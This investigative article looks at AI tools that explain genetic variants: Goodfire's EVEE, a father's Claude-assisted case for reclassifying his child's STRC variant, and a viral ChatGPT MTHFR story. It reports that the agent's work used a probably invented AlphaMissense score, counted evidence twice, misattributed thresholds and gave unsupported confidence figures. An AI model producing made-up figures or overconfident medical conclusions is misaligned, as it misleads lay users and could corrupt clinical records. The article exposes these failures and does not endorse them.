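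These variants make a favorable test. In the data for MAPS, only about 2% of labeled missense variants have three or more stars. Researchers have often published the mechanisms of such well-studied variants, so the training data for both the writer and the judge may include them. Most VUS have no published mechanism. Rewarding specificity could also be a mistake for VUS, because the evidence may support only a vague explanation.

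None of the three criteria directly measures faithfulness, meaning here whether the text follows from the scores and the profile. A reader can check part of this by tracing each statement to its source. An explanation of the STRC nonsense variant might contain the following claims (the wording is invented):

| Claim | Where it comes from | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| The variant creates a premature stop | The DNA sequence and the genetic code | A standard reference table |
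| It weakens a splice acceptor | Evo 2 and an annotation probe | The disruption profile for the prediction, an RNA test for the effect |
| The cell therefore leaves out part of the message | The language model's inference | An RNA test |
| This causes hearing loss | Background data or the language model's general knowledge | Evidence from patients and families |

The second claim could match EVEE's data and still be wrong about the body, because the data are predictions. The third adds a consequence that is not in the profile. Fluent prose can make the two claims look equally well supported.

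The profile may also fail to explain the pathogenicity score, because the probe that produces the score does not use the profile. Glama's page nonetheless calls the profile the key to "understanding WHY a variant is predicted pathogenic or benign". The profile and the score draw on the same embeddings but can still diverge. The shared embeddings do make EVEE's explanations better grounded than those in the skin-lesion experiment, where the language model received only the classifier's verdict.

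ching-goodfire, in *MAPS*, reports a direct check on an early version of that tool. Using the 18 named features in the profile to separate pathogenic from benign variants gave an AUROC of only 0.669. A simple score from a protein model, with no training on labeled variants, gave 0.873, and adding the profile to it raised this to just 0.879. ching-goodfire therefore calls the profile "a lossy explainer, not a predictor" and notes that it left out evolutionary conservation and the stability of the folded protein, which matter a great deal. EVEE has many more annotations and may lose less. But when a score is high for a reason that the profile omits, the language model will still have a list of disruptions to write about.

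Benign variants have such lists too. One benign variant in the gene GNAS had a MAPS score of 0.0002, yet two of its features moved by about five standard deviations. A harmful variant in a related gene, GNAI1, shifted several measures of how tightly the protein packs together by six to eight standard deviations. A specialist might see why the second pattern is worse, but a lay reader who saw only the benign variant's largest disruptions could easily be alarmed.

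Some features add little information beyond which amino acid changed. In the same early tests, a list of amino acids' chemical properties reproduced the measure of local charge better than the probe did (correlations of 0.996 and 0.950). In the sentence "this variant removes a charge the protein needs", the loss of charge is therefore basic chemistry, but the claim that the protein needs the charge requires evidence beyond a measure of charge.

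A newer tool ties its explanations more closely to its scores. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) covers about 9 billion possible single-letter changes, including changes nobody has reported to ClinVar. According to Switzerland Omics, the atlas's developers trained the score on how common variants are in the population, not on clinical labels. They also published a breakdown of each score by input, such as splicing or conservation. The breakdown describes what produced the score but does not show that the predicted effect happens in a patient.

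### Open access and the case for the tool

Goodfire describes its work on EVEE as a preprint under peer review, and wants the explanations reviewed by experts and the predictions tested in experiments. It also warns that the annotation probes can detect only known mechanisms. A variant that causes disease in an unknown way could therefore receive a plausible explanation that names the wrong mechanism.

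Yet anyone can use the website, and in May Goodfire released a connector that makes EVEE available inside chatbots too. The aim was to make the tool "even easier for anyone to use", according to an announcement reproduced in Backlist's *Goodfire open-sources EVEE MCP for genetic variant effect prediction* (2026). The example question in the documentation is whether a variant in the gene FBN1 is pathogenic, "and why?" The connector comes with about 120 lines of guidance for the chatbot, including warnings about how reliable the predictions are for different classes of variant, but the person asking will see those warnings only if the chatbot passes them on.

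People can look up the wrong variant in EVEE because its variant identifiers count positions from 0, whereas ClinVar counts from 1. For example, three of the STRC variants in EVEE change a C to a T at consecutive positions. Someone who copied a position from ClinVar without subtracting 1 could get a fluent explanation of the neighboring variant.

An independent programmer, shyraptor, has connected EVEE to consumer DNA tests. *evee-personalized* takes a raw data file from a company such as 23andMe or AncestryDNA and retrieves EVEE's explanations for the ClinVar variants that the person carries. By default it leaves out benign variants, so a healthy user receives a report of pathogenic, uncertain and otherwise notable results. The sample record describes a common variant in the gene IL10 that ClinVar links to susceptibility to leprosy and hepatitis C. The record is labelled "pathogenic" and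 carries EVEE's rating "confidence: high", which a reader could take to mean that they very probably have a disease-causing variant. shyraptor warns that the tool does not give medical advice, that such labels do not imply a high risk of disease, and that the queries reveal part of a user's genetic makeup to Goodfire.

EVEE is most valuable to people who can test its suggestions. Laboratories cannot run experiments on 2 million VUS one at a time, and AlphaMissense covers only missense variants, while EVEE also covers variants that affect splicing or gene regulation. In the example with 97% sensitivity and specificity, a laboratory that tested only the variants called "pathogenic" would test 124 instead of 1,000 and still include 97 of the 100 harmful ones. About 22% of those "pathogenic" calls would be wrong, which is acceptable for deciding what to test next but far too high for a decision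 about surgery.

The explanation can also indicate which test to run. For example, a predicted splicing fault can be checked with an RNA test, and a predicted fault in the protein with a test of the protein's function. AlphaGenome's developers tested their splicing predictions for the gene DNM1 by making 796 variants and measuring splicing in five cell lines. Switzerland Omics wants a larger trial of this kind on VUS, with the predictions fixed in advance. Patients can't run such an experiment, but they can ask the clinic whether there is a test to confirm the mechanism or rule it out.

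## A father and an AI agent reclassify a child's variant

The father whose notes on EVEE supplied the STRC examples had gone to the site to look up a different variant, his child's. According to STRC Wiki, EVEE had no prediction for it because nobody had submitted it to ClinVar. Before that, in March 2026, he had used an AI agent, a language model that can search databases and run code, to build a case that the variant was likely pathogenic, and had asked the hospital to change its report. After a hearing researcher pointed out a mistake, the father corrected his website to say that the variant was still uncertain.

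He published most of his working, including pages that contradict one another, so outsiders can check each piece of evidence.

### From a hospital report to a letter

The STRC gene carries the instructions for a protein called stereocilin. This protein connects the tiny hairs on certain cells of the inner ear and anchors them to the tectorial membrane, a sheet of tissue above them. Without stereocilin the cells survive, but the ear amplifies sound much less. A person loses hearing this way only if both copies of the gene are faulty.

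The child has moderate hearing loss in both ears. In 2022 a hospital in Hong Kong reported that the copy of STRC from the father was missing altogether, which is clearly pathogenic. The copy from the mother has a missense variant, E1659A, which puts the amino acid alanine (A) in place of glutamic acid (E) at position 1659 of the protein. The laboratory classified this variant as a VUS.

The father builds websites, teaches people about AI and has no training in genetics. On his home page, *STRC c.4976 AC*, he writes that the uncertain label keeps his child out of gene therapy trials. *How I Did This* lists the questions he put to the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When he asked whether the mutation was harmful, the agent found a score of 0.9016 out of 1 in the published predictions of AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind's model for missense variants. When he asked whether other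 species had the same amino acid at that position, it found glutamic acid in all nine mammals it checked. He then asked whether the evidence was enough to reclassify the variant, and on March 15 he sent the hospital a formal request. *STRC Research Methodology* puts the total cost of using the model at $50 to $100.

### Six points or five

The letter relied on four of the criteria that laboratories use. In the points system, they add up as follows:

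| Evidence in the letter | Code | Points claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The child's other copy of STRC has a known pathogenic deletion | PM3 | 2 |
| AlphaMissense and another predictor, REVEL, suggest harm | PP3 | 2 |
| The variant is absent from gnomAD, a large population database | PM2 | 1 |
| Nine mammals have the same amino acid at this position | PP1 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

Six points are just enough for "likely pathogenic". The first version of the website, *STRC p.(Glu1659Ala) Variant Pathogenicity Analysis*, had only the first three rows, which total 5, but listed the variant as likely pathogenic. The comparison of mammals, added later, supplied the sixth point. It is unclear whether the father or the agent had noticed that the first total was too low.

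The mistake was counting a point for the nine mammals under PP1, which requires relatives who have both the disease and the variant. The child has no relatives with hearing loss, so the point cannot count. Without it, the total is 5 and the variant is a VUS.

Moving the mammal evidence to the right code would not restore the point, because PP3 already includes it. A position that has stayed the same over millions of years of evolution is called conserved, and predictors treat conservation as a sign that a change there would do harm. REVEL combines 13 tools and measures, several of which score conservation directly. AlphaMissense also uses conservation, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Genetic Prediction Tools May Misjudge Mutation Risks, Study Finds* (2026).

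Adding up points is valid only if each piece of evidence contributes something the others do not. Here, counting conservation a second time raised the estimated probability that the variant is harmful from about 81% to 90% without any new information.

The comparison was also weaker evidence than it looked. *STRC E1659A*, the father's main page on the classification, argues that "if any change were tolerated, evolution would have explored it". But the surrounding stretch of 13 amino acids was identical in all nine species. Either all 13 positions are essential, or nine mammals are too few and too closely related to show which changes stereocilin can tolerate. Databases that compare 100 vertebrates rate the position as highly conserved, but that evidence also belongs under PP3.

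### The computer predictions and their thresholds

The letter contained a second mistake, which the researcher's reply did not mention, as far as the father's notes show. The father claimed 2 points for the computer predictions. *STRC Research Methodology* justifies this by counting an AlphaMissense score of 0.840 or more as moderate evidence, and it attributes that threshold to *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022). That paper cannot have set a threshold for AlphaMissense, which came out in 2023.

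Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) published the thresholds in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*. They compared each tool's scores for ClinVar variants with laboratories' existing classifications to measure how strongly a given score indicates harm. An AlphaMissense score from 0.792 to 0.905 earns 1 point, and 2 points start at 0.906. The child's variant scored 0.9016, just below the 2-point threshold.

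REVEL did not justify the second point either. The letter gave a REVEL score of 0.65, which earns 1 point under the thresholds from Bergquist and colleagues (1 point from 0.644 to 0.772, and 2 points from 0.773). *STRC Research Methodology* had mistaken 0.644 for the start of moderate evidence. *How I Did This* also mentions the agreement between the two tools as part of the case for 2 points, but ClinGen recommends that a laboratory choose one tool in advance and use only that one, so that it can't try many tools and report the highest result.

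Scoring the predictions at 1 point would have lowered the letter's total from 6 to 5, even if PP1 had applied. Correcting both mistakes lowers it to 4.

*REVEL*, another of the father's notes, later changes the REVEL score from 0.65 to 0.789, which would earn 2 points, and calls this a "critical correction". But *STRC E1659A Computational Tool Testing Results* lists 0.789 on April 8 and 0.6500 on April 9, when the father extracted scores from a large database of predictions. REVEL scores are published in advance, so checking the original file should settle which is right. Until then, the total is 4 or 5, depending on the correct score and on whether a laboratory would have chosen REVEL.

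*STRC Hearing Loss*, a guide that Claude had written for the father in February, was stricter. It said PP3 did not apply, because ClinGen's expert panel on hearing loss requires a REVEL score of at least 0.7. By that rule, a score of 0.65 is too low. Whether the rule covers STRC is debatable, because the guide also says the panel has not published specific rules for that gene.

| How the evidence is counted | Points | Class | Probability of harm |
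|---|---|---|---|
| The letter in March | 6 | Likely pathogenic | 90% |
| The father's correction in April | 5 | VUS-high | 81% |
| AlphaMissense at its published threshold | 4 | VUS-high | 68% |
| REVEL at 0.65, hearing-loss panel's rule | 3 | VUS-mid | 50% |

These probabilities again start from a 10% chance of harm. The point for rarity is also open to question, because ordinary sequencing can confuse STRC with its pseudogene, a 99.6% identical copy elsewhere on the chromosome that no longer works. The February guide therefore calls gnomAD's data on STRC unreliable, but says the point is still likely to apply.

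### Thirty-seven tools out of 38

After the correction, the father tested many more predictors. *STRC E1659A Computational Tool Testing Results* reports that 37 out of 38 tools found the variant damaging and calls this an "overwhelming computational consensus". Five of the tools have thresholds in the paper by Bergquist and colleagues, and they look much less unanimous when those thresholds replace the tools' own labels:

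| Tool | Score | Description in the father's notes | Points at the published thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | 0.9016 | Likely pathogenic | 1 |
| REVEL | 0.65 or 0.789 | Borderline, or pathogenic range | 1 or 2 |
| BayesDel | 0.0861 | Damaging | 0 |
| VEST4 | 0.590 | Moderate pathogenic signal | 0 |
| ESM1b | −7.896 | Strong deleterious | 0 |

Three of the five scores are too close to the middle to count either way. Developers often set a default cutoff to divide variants into two groups, but a clinical laboratory needs to know how strong the evidence from a particular score is. AlphaMissense labels variants that score above 0.564 "likely pathogenic", but Bergquist and colleagues found that a score of 0.564 does not earn even 1 point. They also object to the label, because "likely pathogenic" has a precise clinical meaning that a predictor's output alone cannot satisfy.

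The tools are also not independent of each other. REVEL incorporates SIFT, PolyPhen and VEST, which are counted separately among the 38. The tools can share errors too. AZoLifeSciences describes a test of 50 predictors on 13.5 million mutations, led by Donate Weghorn at the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona. Almost all, including AlphaMissense, overestimated the harm of mutations that are less likely than average to occur. A position can stay the same for a long time because mutations there are rare, even if a change would do little damage. The child's variant swaps an A for a C, one of the less common kinds of change, so this bias may have raised many of the 37 scores together.

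High AlphaMissense scores are also common in this part of the protein. *AlphaMissense*, the father's note on the tool, reports that the tool classifies 69% of the possible substitutions in the surrounding 50 positions as pathogenic. Those classifications may be correct, but with so many of them, a high score does little to distinguish this variant from its neighbors.

### A mechanism built on a wrong number

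The father also wanted to know why the variant was harmful. *STRC Electrostatic Analysis E1659A* attributes the harm to the loss of a negative charge that stereocilin needs to hold on to the tectorial membrane. The variant replaces glutamic acid, which carries that charge, with alanine, which carries none.

The page supports the story by comparing two substitutions, which would be a good test. Aspartic acid (D) is smaller than glutamic acid but has the same charge. If replacing glutamic acid with aspartic acid is harmless and replacing it with alanine is not, the charge is probably what matters. The page gives the aspartic acid substitution an AlphaMissense score of about 0.23, which is benign, and concludes that position 1659 is "a charged anchor point".

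But the score appears to be wrong. *How I Did This* gives 0.9483 for the same substitution, in an extract that shows the column names of the AlphaMissense file. *Reclassification Evidence*, the website's main evidence page, lists the scores for all 19 possible substitutions to four decimal places and agrees. These are the ones that bear on the argument:

| Replacement for glutamic acid | Charge | Score in the full list | Score on the mechanism page |
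|---|---|---|---|
| Glutamine | None | 0.8460 | about 0.81 |
| Alanine (the child's variant) | None | 0.9016 | 0.9016 |
| Glycine | None | 0.9191 | about 0.88 |
| Lysine | Positive | 0.9272 | about 0.92 |
| Aspartic acid | Negative | 0.9483 | about 0.23 |

In the full list, the lowest score belongs to glutamine, which is about the same size as glutamic acid but has no charge. The substitution that keeps the charge scores higher. This is weak evidence that size matters more than charge, because all 19 scores are high and the differences are small. AlphaMissense predicts that almost any change at this position is harmful, but the scores can't be used to tell why.

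The father's notes do not explain where 0.23 came from. Chemists would expect aspartic acid to be the mildest replacement, and several other scores on the mechanism page are rounded and slightly off. A language model may have filled in plausible numbers instead of reading them from the file. A lay user would have trouble noticing this, because the wrong number made the explanation more coherent.

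*Electrostatic Analysis*, a public version of the page, still concludes that the loss of charge is the cause, even though that explanation has lost its main evidence. The same page states that all 19 substitutions score as likely pathogenic.

Both pages also add up standard textbook energies for the bonds that glutamic acid might form. From the total of 8.62 kilocalories per mole, they conclude that the altered protein binds the membrane roughly two million times more weakly. The arithmetic is about right, but the calculation applies only if glutamic acid touches the membrane and pairs with a positive charge there, which is the claim in dispute. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. The cited range for the energy of such a pairing is 1 to 5 kilocalories per mole, and the calculation uses 4.15. With 1 instead, binding would drop about 10,000-fold.

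The notes treat other results as support for the same explanation, whichever way they came out. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, gave nearly the same structure with and without the variant. A harmless variant could easily produce that result, and predictors of this kind often miss the effect of a single substitution. But *STRC AlphaFold3 Computational Experiments* concludes from the similarity that the harm must lie in the charge. Another program, DynaMut2, predicted that the variant made the protein slightly less stable, and the notes cite this as further confirmation that the charge was important.

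The child's moderate hearing loss is consistent with STRC being the cause, but it doesn't show what this variant does to the protein. *Electrostatic Analysis* says that variants which eliminate stereocilin cause profound deafness, so a moderate loss suggests a protein that still partly works, which would fit the mechanism. However, *STRC Gene Hearing Loss* (2026), another guide among the father's notes, says that any combination of two faulty copies is expected to cause the same mild-to-moderate loss.

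### Why the standard tools "failed"

The notes contain a second persuasive mechanism, which concerns the prediction software. *STRC Pseudogene Problem* argues that the pseudogene causes older predictors such as SIFT and PolyPhen-2 to rate harmful STRC variants as safe. It attributes the laboratory's uncertain classification to this error and says that SIFT scored the child's variant as "Tolerated".

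The results do not fit the explanation that the pseudogene made SIFT and PolyPhen-2 clear the variant. *How I Did This* reports that both tools returned nothing for it, and in the April tests both scored it as damaging. The pseudogene may still cause problems for other variants. PrimateAI was the only one of 38 tools to predict a tolerated change, and its prediction was also attributed to the pseudogene, although nobody had tested whether that was the reason.

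A more important question is whether the variant is in STRC or in its pseudogene. The February guide advised the father to have the hospital confirm that it is in STRC, using a test designed to tell the two sequences apart. *STRC Long-Read Diagnostics 2025* still lists ruling out interference from the pseudogene as a way to strengthen the case. If the variant turned out to be in the pseudogene, neither the predictions nor the evidence from the other copy of STRC would apply.

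### Who caught the mistake

The father had written to several scientists who work on gene therapy for STRC, including Jeffrey Holt of Boston Children's Hospital, whose group had restored hearing in mice without a working STRC gene. On March 31, Holt and a geneticist colleague explained that PP1 requires affected relatives and that conservation belongs under PP3. The father removed the point the next day and changed the classification to VUS-high, a category that Holt's laboratory uses. The draft national standard also classifies 4 or 5 points as VUS-high, so the new classification would still apply even if the corrected total is one point too high.

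The hospital separately turned down the request, telling the father there was not enough evidence, so the mistake would probably not have reached the child's medical record even without Holt's reply. The hospital's genetics panel meets once a year, next in November 2026, so the official classification may have changed since.

Outside review caught the mistake here because someone who knew the classification codes read the relevant page closely. *How I Did This* describes earlier replies from researchers as encouraging and confirming that the approach was sound, but an expert on gene therapy does not necessarily know those codes. The father also helped by publishing his reasoning and correcting it promptly, and few parents with a VUS could expect a reply from a leading laboratory. People who make a similar mistake in private leave no record, so this case cannot show how often such mistakes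 occur or are caught.

Easier checks were available, including VarSome, a website that applies the classification rules automatically. It returned "uncertain significance", counting the variant's rarity as evidence that it was harmful and applying one criterion in favor of harmlessness. It presumably did not account for the deletion on the other copy.

The AI-written guide from February also had the right class, five weeks before the letter. According to the guide, two moderate and two supporting criteria were necessary, the variant met only one of each, and the VUS classification was "technically correct". So gaps in the AI's knowledge were not the only obstacle. In February the AI was writing a general guide to the diagnosis, but in March the father was looking for evidence that would change the class. This difference in purpose may have mattered, but the software and the evidence also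 differed, so one case can't show why the answers diverged.

The February guide also had a calibration problem. It put the probability that STRC was the cause at 85% to 95%, "estimated by clinical geneticists in analogous situations", but named no geneticists and showed no calculation. The two criteria it accepted correspond to a probability of about 50%. A doctor could reasonably give a higher estimate after considering the child's symptoms, and the guide's estimate may turn out to be right. But a lay user who read both "technically correct" and "almost certainly" would have had good reason to see the VUS label as a formality.

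The correction did not reach every page. A summary page, also called *STRC Hearing Loss*, still lists the variant as likely pathogenic and the diagnosis as confirmed. It includes guidance on when to consult it, so the agent may repeat the old classification as fact. *STRC E1659A Computational Tool Audit* (2026), dated ten days after the correction, includes a plan to submit the variant to ClinVar as likely pathogenic. That would have put an unsupported classification where other families and laboratories could find it. *STRC Research Methodology* records the mistake but still includes navigating the guidelines "correctly" in its list of what AI made possible.

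That claim is too strong, but the AI did help a father with no training find the relevant databases, learn which kinds of evidence count and assemble a case that specialists could evaluate. A parent would have struggled to do that ten years ago. Two of the four criteria in the letter, PM3 and PM2, were reasonable.

### What depended on the classification

*STRC E1659A* lists several reasons for wanting a firmer classification. Most gene therapy trials require a confirmed pathogenic variant. A "likely pathogenic" result would also strengthen the family's application for disability benefits and clarify the risk for future children.

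The trials were a less urgent reason than the home page suggests. No trial of gene therapy for STRC had begun by March 2026, and the father expected the first in 2028 or 2029. Holt told him that "many sites might be willing to allow enrollment with VUS-high" when the other copy is clearly pathogenic. A wrong classification could also do harm in a trial, because if something other than STRC is causing the hearing loss, the child would be exposed to surgery and a virus carrying a gene the child does not need.

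The variant's classification matters much more for family planning than for the child's present care, since hearing aids and regular hearing tests are appropriate either way. If both variants are harmful, each further child of the same parents has a one in four chance of inheriting both. If E1659A is harmless, STRC does not explain the hearing loss, and the true cause may carry a different risk. Parents who tested a pregnancy for the two STRC variants could then get a clear result that doesn't predict whether the child will have hearing loss.

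### Evidence that could change the class

More predictions and a more detailed mechanism are unlikely to help, because PP3 already covers the predictions and no laboratory has tested the mechanism. Testing it would be difficult because, according to the February guide, no validated laboratory test exists for missense variants in STRC, and blood and skin cells do not use the gene, so the child's blood or skin would not show the variant's effect.

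The child's symptoms might earn a point under PP4, which applies when a patient's condition closely matches a particular gene. The mistake over the AlphaMissense threshold still matters here, because one more point would make the variant likely pathogenic if added to the father's corrected total of 5, but not if added to 4. A laboratory might not award the point, though, because moderate hearing loss has many causes.

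Finding the variant in an unrelated patient whose other copy of STRC also has a pathogenic variant would help more. According to the February guide, ClinGen's rules would then raise PM3 from moderate to strong, or from 2 points to 4, which would raise the total from 4 to 6. Holt found no such patient among 70,000 cases in one research database or in Franklin, a platform that thousands of clinical laboratories use. Submitting the variant to ClinVar as a VUS would let another laboratory recognize it if it turns up again.

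## The MTHFR story: a common variant, a vitamin and a recovery

The father of the child with the STRC variant published enough of his reasoning for a stranger to find the mistake. A much better-known story about AI and a genetic result gives readers far less to check. In 2025 an anonymous Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT had attributed more than ten years of symptoms to a variant in the MTHFR gene. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared the post on X, and several websites presented it as a case that ChatGPT had solved. The original post has since disappeared.

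### What the post claimed

According to the post quoted in The Daily Dot's *My doctor was super shocked*, doctors had ordered a spinal MRI, a CT scan, detailed blood work and a check for Lyme disease without finding a cause for the user's symptoms. A Function Health test then showed that the user had two copies of the MTHFR variant A1298C. ChatGPT took the lab results and symptom history and concluded that they fitted the variant. The user's vitamin B12 level looked normal, but with this variant the body "may not be utilizing" the vitamin correctly, so the user needed supplements. The doctor was "super shocked" and said it all added up. The symptoms then "largely resolved", according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Post Reignites Debate Over AI’s Role in Medical Advice*, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped identify a genetic MTHFR mutation* adds that this took a few months.

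All of this comes from the post alone. The press accounts include no genetic report, B12 value or supplement dose, and nobody interviewed the doctor. They do not name the symptoms, so a reader can't judge whether a B12 problem could have caused them. Such posts can be fiction. BGR's *The Fake Story Of How ChatGPT Saved Someone's Life* describes another viral Reddit post, in which ChatGPT had supposedly recognized a heart attack in time. The poster later admitted that ChatGPT had written the post. There is no sign that the MTHFR story is invented, but its explanation has problems even if every detail is true.

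Some retellings made the story stronger. The Decoder credits ChatGPT with pointing to the mutation, although a genetic test had already found it, as The Daily Dot notes. PYMNTS calls the mutation "rare", whereas the user had put it at 7% to 12% of the population, and presents the doctor's remark as a confirmed diagnosis. The Decoder also describes the problem as poor absorption of B12 rather than trouble using it. Poor absorption would tend to lower the level in the blood, so a normal level is evidence against it.

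### From the gene to the symptoms

The MTHFR enzyme converts folate (vitamin B9) into methylfolate, the main form in the blood. A second enzyme, methionine synthase, uses methylfolate to turn a substance called homocysteine into methionine, which the body needs for many reactions. Methionine synthase works only with B12. The gene and the vitamin therefore do belong to neighboring steps of one pathway, which makes the story sound plausible. But it depends on a longer chain of claims:

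| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The user has two copies of A1298C | A genetic test, according to the post |
| A1298C makes the enzyme less active | Good |
| The less active enzyme disturbs folate or homocysteine | Weak for A1298C alone |
| The disturbance stops the body from using B12 | None in the known biochemistry |
| Failure to use B12 caused the symptoms | No reported test |
| B12 supplements relieved them | The timing of the recovery |

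A1298C replaces glutamic acid with alanine, the same swap as in the child's STRC variant, so it too removes a negative charge from a protein. For A1298C, researchers have measured the effect. *Potential Links between Impaired One-Carbon Metabolism Due to Polymorphisms, Inadequate B-Vitamin Status*, a review, puts the enzyme's activity at about 70% of normal. Yet most of the studies it covers found no rise in homocysteine, even in people with two copies. A variant can thus weaken a protein and still have little effect on the body, which matters when a chatbot explains a VUS.

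CDC's *MTHFR Gene Variant and Folic Acid Facts* says there isn't enough evidence that A1298C alone significantly affects how the body processes folate. Another common variant, C677T, has a stronger effect, but even people with two copies have only about 16% less folate in their blood than people with none who get the same amount of folic acid. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *What to know about MTHFR testing* cites the CDC page as of February 2026 and likewise tells patients that their enzyme works well enough.

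The reasoning fails at the fourth claim. MTHFR acts before the step that needs B12 and does not handle B12 itself. A lack of B12, however, is well known to interfere with the folate pathway. Without B12, methionine synthase stalls and methylfolate builds up because the body cannot convert it back. *Clinical Pathobiochemistry of Vitamin B12 Deficiency* calls this the "folate trap". A slow MTHFR enzyme would instead produce less methylfolate. A second enzyme, methylmalonyl-CoA mutase, also needs B12, but it is not part of the folate pathway, so a fault in MTHFR gives no reason to expect a problem with it.

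ChatGPT was right more generally that a person can have a B12 problem despite a normal blood level. *A case of vitamin B12 deficiency neurological syndrome in a young adult* (Ailliet, Vandenberghe and colleagues, 2022) describes a 23-year-old woman with muscle weakness and hallucinations who was first diagnosed with "catatonic depression". She had cobalamin C deficiency, an inherited disorder of B12 metabolism in which the blood level is typically normal. *The Toxic Legacy of Recreational Nitrous Oxide Use* reports that nitrous oxide can inactivate B12 while the blood level stays in the normal range. Both problems can occur in people without an MTHFR variant.

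Professional guidance fits this reading. Hickey, Curry and Toriello (2013), in *ACMG Practice Guideline: lack of evidence for MTHFR polymorphism testing*, list two copies of A1298C among the genotypes unlikely to matter clinically. They advise against ordering the test to investigate blood clots or repeated miscarriage, and warn that people often wrongly blame medical problems on MTHFR. They add that a geneticist who sees such a patient should make sure the symptoms have been properly investigated. The guideline is old and notes that A1298C had been studied less than C677T, so it cannot rule out a small effect on unspecified symptoms. Bashford, Hickey and colleagues (2020) published an addendum, and *Homocysteine in the Cardiovascular Setting*, a 2025 review, still cites the guideline's advice. The review adds that the American Heart Association does not recommend routine MTHFR testing for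 any group of patients. The user wondered why no doctor had thought to test for the mutation, but not testing was consistent with this guidance.

### The base rate

Having two copies of A1298C is common. The user's 7% to 12% matches the range in ARUP Laboratories' *Methylenetetrahydrofolate Reductase (MTHFR) 2 Variants* (2024), and *A Study of the MTHFR Gene Prevalence* gives 9% for the general population. If the true figure is 10% and the genotype has nothing to do with the symptoms, about 100 of every 1,000 people with the symptoms will have it, and so will about 100 of every 1,000 people without them. Finding it in one patient would therefore provide no evidence about the cause.

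If the genotype does raise the risk, finding it means more, but the effect has to be large before it becomes the likely explanation. Suppose carriers develop the symptoms *r* times as often as other people. Of every *r* cases among carriers, 1 would have happened anyway and *r* − 1 are due to the genotype. The chance that it caused a particular carrier's symptoms is then roughly (*r* − 1)/*r*:

| Risk in carriers relative to others (*r*) | Share of patients with the genotype | Chance that it caused a carrier's symptoms |
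|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 10% | 0% |
| 1.26 | 12% | 21% |
| 2 | 18% | 50% |
| 10 | 53% | 90% |

The second row uses Hickey and colleagues' figure for stroke in people with two copies of C677T, the stronger variant. They describe even that link as possibly weak. For there to be a 90% chance that the genotype caused a patient's symptoms, it would have to multiply the risk by ten, and more than half of all patients with the symptoms would carry it. Researchers would probably have noticed this, since more than 50 US laboratories were already testing the gene in 2013.

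A chatbot that receives an MTHFR result will often have a variant to explain, because over half of Americans have one, according to Undark's *Online Misinformation Fuels a Fight Over Folic Acid* (2021). Websites were blaming MTHFR variants for dozens of health problems long before the Reddit post, and 23andMe (2023) complained about them. ChatGPT's training text probably included many such claims, so ChatGPT could have linked the variant to almost any list of symptoms without evidence about this patient, much as a chatbot can link a low anion gap to low albumin.

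### Inferring a mechanism from a recovery

The recovery is the most persuasive part of the story, but it has several possible explanations. Long-lasting symptoms often come and go, and people tend to try new treatments when they feel worst, so some improve soon afterward whatever they take. A placebo response is also plausible in someone who got an explanation after ten years and heard a doctor endorse it.

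The user may also have had an ordinary B12 deficiency. A "seemingly normal" result could fall between 180 and 350 nanograms per liter of total B12, which British guidance from NICE treats as indeterminate, according to *GP Dr Ed Pooley summarises NICE’s new guidance on vitamin B12 deficiency*. NICE acknowledges in its *Consultation comments and responses* that there is no gold-standard test, so even a higher result would not rule out a deficiency. The recovery cannot show that MTHFR was responsible, because the supplements could also have cured a deficiency with another cause, such as a stomach disease.

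Two blood tests before treatment would have narrowed the possibilities. Hannibal, Lysne and colleagues (2016), in *Biomarkers and Algorithms for the Diagnosis of Vitamin B12 Deficiency*, explain that when B12's two enzymes fail, homocysteine and methylmalonic acid accumulate. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Methylmalonic acid | Homocysteine |
|---|---|---|
| The body lacks B12 or cannot use it | High | High |
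| A slow MTHFR enzyme disturbs folate | Normal | Normal or high |
| Natural improvement or placebo, with no vitamin problem | Normal | Normal |

Methylmalonic acid and homocysteine are imperfect markers of B12 deficiency. *B Vitamin Deficiencies and Associated Neuropathies* calls methylmalonic acid the most sensitive and specific marker, but notes that kidney problems can raise both substances and an underactive thyroid can raise homocysteine. Sands, Jawed and colleagues summarize the British advice in *Vitamin B12 deficiency*, which is to consider measuring methylmalonic acid when a patient has symptoms and an indeterminate B12 result. After someone has taken supplements for a while, a normal result doesn't show what the level was before they started.

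Two high values would have supported B12 treatment without implicating the gene. Stopping and restarting the supplement, without the patient knowing which pills contained B12, could show whether the vitamin helped. But this test would be slow, because the liver stores a lot of B12, and unwise if the deficiency was real, because it could damage nerves.

To test whether the gene matters, researchers would have to randomly assign B12 or a placebo to people with the same symptoms, some with the genotype and some without. If B12 helped people with and without the genotype equally, the genotype would be irrelevant. *Three Essential Facts About MTHFR, Riboflavin, and Precision Hypertension Care* (Pkhakadze, 2026) describes a similar trial of riboflavin (vitamin B2), which the MTHFR enzyme does need. The trial compared riboflavin's effect on blood pressure across C677T genotypes. People with two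 copies of the variant seemed to have a specific weakness that riboflavin corrects, but Pkhakadze wants the result replicated before doctors act on it.

A wrong explanation of an illness can do harm even when the treatment is safe. Hickey and colleagues consider the risk from B12 and folic acid supplements low, but warn that vitamin B6 can cause nerve damage and loss of coordination, which a patient might mistake for the original illness. If the real cause of a B12 deficiency is autoimmune gastritis, a disease of the stomach lining, blaming a gene could delay its diagnosis. Pooley notes that people with this disease have a higher risk of stomach cancer. Undark reports that naturopaths, chiropractors and others have led people to question whether they should take folic acid at all. Avoiding folic acid before a pregnancy would remove protection against neural tube defects, serious malformations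 of the baby's brain or spine. The CDC says people with MTHFR variants can process folic acid and should not avoid it.

### Diagnoses that later tests confirmed

Other chatbot stories are better supported. In Michigan Public's *'ChatGPT saved my life'*, an NPR report from January 2026, Bethany Crystal of New York describes waking from a nap with red spots all over her legs. ChatGPT told her, "You need immediate evaluation for possible bleeding risk." Doctors eventually diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, an autoimmune disorder that can reduce platelets, the blood cells that help clots form.

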